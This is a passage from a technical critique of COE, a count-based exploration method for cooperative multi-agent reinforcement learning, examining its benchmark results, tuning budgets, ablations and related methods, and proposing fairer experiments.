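| 2s-vs-1sc, win rate | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
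| 3s-vs-5z, win rate | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.65 ± 0.30 | 0.87 ± 0.16 | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

COE is clearly ahead on the three larger foraging tasks. On Sparse Spread, its interval runs from about 0.25 to 3.97, which contains the scores of all the other methods. Taking the highest of 41 tests also favours a method whose results vary more, because it is more likely to score high once by chance.

### How strong the competition was

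QMIX started with entirely random actions and reduced their share to zero over the first 50,000 steps. For the remaining 98.75% of training, it always took the action with the highest estimated value. Zhao and colleagues also tried spreading the reduction over 200,000 steps and found 50,000 better on every benchmark, but the share fell to zero in both cases. A QMIX team that kept taking 5% random actions would have been a more useful comparison for an exploration method.

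COE was also tuned over far more settings than EMC or QMIX. Its search covered three learning rates, three hash sizes and 26 combinations of the three constants, or 234 settings per benchmark, compared with 21 for EMC and 6 for QMIX. With three seeds per setting, COE had 702 training runs per benchmark and QMIX had 18. If all settings were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 234 would on average score about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 6 about 1.3. Fresh seeds in the final runs would remove that luck, but a larger search would still be more likely to include a good setting.

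This search used three of the nine reported tasks (Sparse Tag, 15x15-3p-5f and 3s-vs-5z). COE's lead on 15x15-4p-3f and 15x15-4p-5f is more convincing because the search did not use them.

The comparison leaves out CMAE, an earlier method for teams. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) explains that CMAE counts visits only within a restricted part of the state description. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that on three tasks with sparse rewards, CMAE succeeded every time within three million steps, while two older exploration methods needed more than 300 million to succeed 80% of the time. On tasks with dense rewards, CMAE did about as well as its baselines. Both SMAC battles in COE's experiments have dense rewards, and Zhao and colleagues cite the view that SMAC was not designed to test cooperative exploration.

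### Which bonuses were switched on

Two of the altered versions change only the bonuses. One replaces the conditional counts with independent counts. The other, the central-count version, has no acting bonus, only a reward bonus based on the count of the whole joint action.

The table shows the settings that the search selected.

| Benchmark | Version | Hash bits | $c_{\text{act}}$ | $c_{\text{rew}}$ | $c_{\text{boot}}$ |
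|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | COE | 8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| | Independent counts | 8 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| | Central count | 8 | – | 0.05 | – |
| Foraging | COE | 16 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| | Independent counts | 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Central count | 8 | – | 0.01 | – |
| SMAC | COE | 8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| | Independent counts | 12 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| | Central count | 16 | – | 0.05 | – |

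COE never used all three bonuses at once, because the bonus in the bootstrapped target was zero on every benchmark. These experiments give no reason to include that bonus. Leaving it out also simplifies implementation, because it is the one that makes the best joint action hard to find.

The particle tasks offer the cleanest comparison because COE and the central-count version use the same learning rate, hash size and reward bonus there, and differ only in COE's acting bonus. The average return on Sparse Tag was 0.65 with the acting bonus and 0.49 without it, and on Sparse Spread it was 0.79 with the bonus and 0.75 without. On Adversary, the highest score was slightly lower with the bonus (22.7 against 23.0). The acting bonus therefore probably helped on Sparse Tag and made little difference on the other two tasks.

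But this compares an acting bonus based on conditional counts to no acting bonus. To test whether conditioning the counts matters, we would need two versions that both have an acting bonus and differ only in how they count, and the table has no such pair. The independent-count version lacks COE's reward bonus on the particle tasks, and on foraging it has two extra bonuses and a different hash size.

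Foraging provides the best evidence for conditional counts, because COE used only the acting bonus there. COE's highest score on 15x15-4p-3f was 0.93, compared with 0.75 for independent counts and 0.48 for the central count, and the intervals don't overlap. COE and the independent-count version were tuned over the same range of constants and hash sizes. On the other two large foraging tasks, COE also scored higher than independent counts (0.45 to 0.37 and 0.69 to 0.52), but the intervals overlap.

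The size of the bonus probably doesn't explain these gains. With 16 bits and four agents, most counts stay at zero, so the rule for untried actions may have mattered more than the constant of 0.01. An experiment that varied this rule would show whether COE's success on foraging comes from a UCT-style bonus or from working through untried combinations in order.

### The same program under two names

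SMAC is the only one of the three benchmarks in which agents clearly lack information, because each unit sees only what is within a fixed distance. The foraging tasks and Adversary are fully observable, and in Sparse Tag and Sparse Spread the agents see everything except one another's velocities. We therefore have to look at SMAC to judge whether conditional counts help agents with partial views.

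On SMAC, the hyperparameter search set COE's acting bonus to zero. The bootstrapped bonus is also zero, so only the reward bonus remains. That bonus depends on the count of the whole joint action, so no agent's choice depends on a conditional count. According to the published settings, COE on SMAC is the central-count version with 8 hash bits instead of 16.

Yet on 3s-vs-5z, COE had an average return of 16.03 and a highest win rate of 97%, while the central-count version had 13.36 and 61%. Conditional counts cannot explain this gap, which leaves the hash size, chance, or a difference in the code that the settings don't show.

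Chance looks like a large part of the explanation. Both searches could combine a reward constant of 0.05 and the same learning rate with either 8 or 16 bits, and both used 3s-vs-5z to pick the winner. Yet 8 bits won in the search for COE, and 16 won in the search for the central-count version. If the two programs are identical at these settings, three seeds were not enough to rank 8 and 16 bits consistently.

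The central-count version had a win rate of 61%, plus or minus 37 points, with five seeds. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of seeds, so narrowing this one to plus or minus 10 points would take almost 70 seeds.

### Why the direct copy of UCT did badly

In the other two altered versions, the values as well as the counts depend on what the preceding agents chose, as in UCT. Each agent learns a value for its action from its own history, plus a correction based on the preceding agents' choices. It acts on the sum during training, then drops the correction afterwards because it can no longer see those choices. In the direct copy of UCT, each agent learns these values separately, while the last version adds QMIX's mixing network.

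| Highest score | COE | Direct copy of UCT | Copy with mixing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Tag | 1.60 | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| Sparse Spread | 2.11 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| Foraging 15x15-3p-5f | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-3f | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Foraging 15x15-4p-5f | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 3s-vs-5z, win rate | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The direct copy's average return on Sparse Tag was only 0.07. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it does badly because it ignores that each agent sees only part of the situation, but this explanation fits the results poorly. In Sparse Tag the agents see almost everything, and adding the mixing network raised the average to 0.83, above COE's 0.65, although the agents saw no more than before. On 3s-vs-5z, where the agents do have partial views, the direct copy won up to 93% of its battles.

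The missing mixing network is a more likely cause on Sparse Tag. Without it, each agent has to learn from a team reward that depends mostly on what the others do. The search also set the acting constant to 0 for the direct copy on the particle tasks and to 0.05 for the version with the mixing network. The direct copy therefore scored 0.07 without using UCT's selection rule.

Foraging complicates this account, because the mixing network worsened the results on all three large tasks. Conditional values have a drawback there unrelated to hidden information, because the agents learn from behaviour they can't repeat once they have to choose without knowing one another's actions. COE avoids this mismatch in its values, and it outperformed both versions on all three tasks.

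### A game that suits separate values

In Zhao and colleagues' small game with eight agents and three actions each, averages that ignored the other agents worked almost as well as conditional ones. This supports COE's design, but the game makes it easy for separate values to succeed.

In the simplest version, only one joint action can earn a reward (1, with probability 0.9). For any one agent, let $P$ be the probability that its seven teammates all choose correctly. The agent's correct action then has an expected reward of $0.9P$, and its other two actions have an expected reward of 0. When the teammates choose at random, $P$ is 1/2,187, so the difference is tiny. An agent that ignores its teammates may therefore learn slowly, but its average reward for the correct action never falls below its average for either of the others.

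The foraging tasks and the two sparse particle tasks are similar in this respect. A failed attempt to pick up food takes up the team's time but brings no penalty.

Now change the game so that failed coordination does some damage. Call one of the three actions A. The team earns 1 if all eight agents choose A, 0 if none of them does, and loses $c$ if some do and others don't. If each teammate chooses A with probability $q$, an agent's two options are worth

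$$\text{A: } q^7 - c\,(1-q^7), \qquad \text{not A: } -c\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^7\bigr).$$

A is the better choice only if

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^7 > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 1, A looks better only if each teammate chooses it more than 47.5% of the time. Agents that choose at random choose A only a third of the time, and then any penalty above about 0.008 makes it look worse.

Finding the reward does not solve the problem. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the program has tried each of the 6,561 joint actions once. The team earned 1 on one of those tries, but each agent's average for A is −0.999, while its average for each other action is −0.941. If an agent's values don't depend on what the preceding agents chose, all eight agents now prefer the other actions to A.

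With conditional averages, seven of the agents would choose correctly as soon as the first agent chose A, because every other reply then loses 1. The first agent's average for A would still be misleading because it includes all the bad replies. That agent would need either to value A by the best reply found so far or to have a much larger bonus while the others learn, as in Kao and colleagues' method for a leader and a follower.

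Two agents are enough to produce the effect in practice. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two agents each have three actions. The team earns 8 if both choose the first action, $a_1$, loses 12 if only one does, and earns 0 if neither does.

If the other agent chooses at random, $a_1$ earns −5.33 on average and the other actions earn −4. QMIX estimated the value of the best pair at −7.76 instead of 8, and chose a pair that earns 0. When the penalties were 0 instead of −12, it found the best pair.

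The failure here cannot be due only to how rarely the agents try the best pair, which is the cause Zhang and colleagues give. QMIX can represent two rankings in this game, one with $a_1$ last and one with $a_1$ first. If all nine pairs are equally common, the best fit has a total squared error of 320 with $a_1$ last and 288 with $a_1$ first. Training still settled on the worse ranking, with $a_1$ last, probably because $a_1$ had the lowest early average for each agent. Trying the best pair more often would help with either cause.

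With conditional averages, the agents in the two-agent game recover quickly. After one try of each pair, the second agent has learned that $a_1$ is the right reply to $a_1$. If the first agent then tries $a_1$ three more times, its average for that action rises above 0.

### Optimism about the best outcome

Zhang and colleagues' own method gives each agent a second network, which estimates optimistic values by giving good results more weight than bad ones. Training moves the sum of the agents' optimistic values towards the observed return. The update has full weight when the return is higher than the sum, but a weight of only 0.01 in the matrix games and 0.5 in SMAC when it is lower. When an agent explores, it draws an action from these optimistic values instead of choosing uniformly at random.

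In the game above, the sum for the best pair approaches 8. If the agents share it equally, each has an optimistic value of about 4 for $a_1$ and 0 for the others. The softmax function, which turns values into probabilities, then gives $a_1$ a probability of about 96%. Both agents choose it in about 93% of exploratory steps, compared with 11% under uniform choice. QMIX with this kind of exploration estimated the best pair's value at 7.8.

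The method also did well in a predator–prey task where each predator sees only a 5 by 5 area. Two predators must capture the prey together to earn 10, and a lone attempt loses 2 or 4. With the penalty of 4, QMIX learned to catch the prey only with optimistic exploration. It learned to do nothing when it explored with random actions, with noise added to its values, or with a curiosity reward. COE also adds a novelty bonus to QMIX, so it may fail here too, although nobody has shown that it would.

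On six SMAC maps, with five seeds each, the optimistic version of QMIX won at least as often as the strongest alternatives. Its lead over plain QMIX may not come from exploration alone, because it also calculates training targets with an extra network that lacks QMIX's restriction.

Remembering the best outcome works poorly when rewards are noisy. In one version of Zhao and colleagues' game, the good joint action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.8, so every joint action sometimes gives 1. With a weight of 0.01 for disappointing results, the optimistic estimates would be about 0.999 and 0.998, whereas ordinary averages would differ by 0.1. The penalty game and the noisy game therefore test opposite strengths, and a study that uses only one of them could make either method look better, depending on which game it uses.

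### Counting beliefs and comparing observations

COE counts full states, which the agents can't see after training. SMPE², the method in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025), instead counts beliefs that each agent can calculate from its own observation. A belief is a short list of numbers produced by a trained network, and a second network tries to reconstruct from it the useful parts of what the other agents see. SMPE² hashes each belief with SimHash and adds a reward of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has had a belief with that hash code. The counts ignore the teammates' actions.

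Kontogiannis and colleagues tested SMPE² on foraging tasks with limited sight and on a warehouse benchmark where robots see a 3 by 3 area, using six random seeds. On the two foraging tasks with an 11 by 11 grid, SMPE² learned to collect food, while every other method they tested scored zero. Counting raw observations instead of beliefs gave worse results, and SMPE² failed completely without the count bonus on the tasks where they tried removing it.

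Kontogiannis and colleagues note that QMIX is known to do poorly on foraging, and that two exploration methods based on it, EMC and MASER, failed to fix this. SMPE² instead builds on MAA2C, in which each agent learns a policy directly and a central network evaluates the results during training. COE's lead over QMIX on foraging therefore doesn't show that COE would beat plain MAA2C, which has no exploration bonus. On one foraging task, MAA2C took 37 minutes of computing time, SMPE² took 73 minutes and EMC took almost 30 hours.

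*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026) looks at how an agent's observation fits with those of its teammates. It compares the agent's current observation with its previous one, which stands in for what the agent would have observed if it had stayed where it was while the others moved. The method estimates how common each observation is, given what the teammates observe, by counting similar past observations.

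Aydeniz and colleagues describe this as a reward for observations that fit the team's joint behaviour, but their published procedure reverses the sign before calculating the final reward. If the current observation has 10 similar ones in memory and the previous one has 1, the reward is about 0.14. With the numbers swapped, it is about 2.06. The agent therefore earns more for moving from a familiar situation to an unfamiliar one, which makes the reward closer to a visit-count bonus than they describe.

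Aydeniz and colleagues ran 10 seeds per task. In the hardest tasks, teams of three to six rovers earned a reward only if all of them observed the same distant point together. Teams whose rovers were each rewarded for varying their own observations never managed this, but teams with the new reward did. It helped that the program multiplied the exploration reward by the point's value once a rover came close enough to observe it. The researchers expect their estimates to become less accurate in larger teams.

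None of these three studies tests COE. Kontogiannis and colleagues cite it as related work, and the other two studies don't mention it. The methods start from different learners and use different tasks, so their scores can't be compared with COE's.

### Comparisons a new study should run

1. **Change only the counts.** Run the same learner with no acting bonus, with independent counts and with conditional counts. Keep the learning rate, hash size, reward bonus and rule for untried actions the same. Then repeat the last two with conditional values, which gives all four combinations of counts and values.

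2. **Check that the bonus is on.** Report the chosen constants next to the scores, and how often the bonus changed an agent's action. If the search sets the acting constant to zero, the result says nothing about conditional counts.

3. **Hide information in one task at a time.** Foraging works well for this, because researchers can limit how far the agents see and leave everything else unchanged. If conditional counts help with full sight but not with a range of two squares, the difference must come from what the agents can't see.

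4. **Include penalties and noise.** Use the game with one good joint action, the version with a penalty for partial coordination, and a version in which bad joint actions often pay off by luck. Start with two agents and increase the number, since a method may solve the smallest game and still fail with eight agents.

5. **Use strong opponents.** QMIX should keep some random actions throughout training. On foraging, MAA2C without a bonus belongs in the comparison, and so does SMPE². At least one opponent should do without a separate novelty reward. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) reports that agents trained to reach a goal outperformed MASER when the only reward was 1 at the goal, and attributes this partly to exploration that emerged during training. Planners such as MALinZero and NonZero use far more computation per step, so a comparison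 with them should also equalize computing time.

6. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** Tune on tasks that don't appear in the final results, and show how the scores change around the chosen setting. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* does some of this, with separate analyses of baseline tuning and of how its exploration budget adapts to the size of the team.

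7. **Vary the hash and the order of the agents.** Test several hash sizes for every version that counts, and draw a new random matrix for each seed. Reverse the order in which the agents choose, or shuffle it between runs. A gain that disappears under another order may come from which agent happened to go first.

8. **Test the team without the bonus.** Report the score at the end of training as well as the average over all tests, with every bonus removed and each agent using only its own observations. Choose the number of seeds from the spread in a pilot run. On a task like 3s-vs-5z, five seeds can make two copies of the same program look like different methods.
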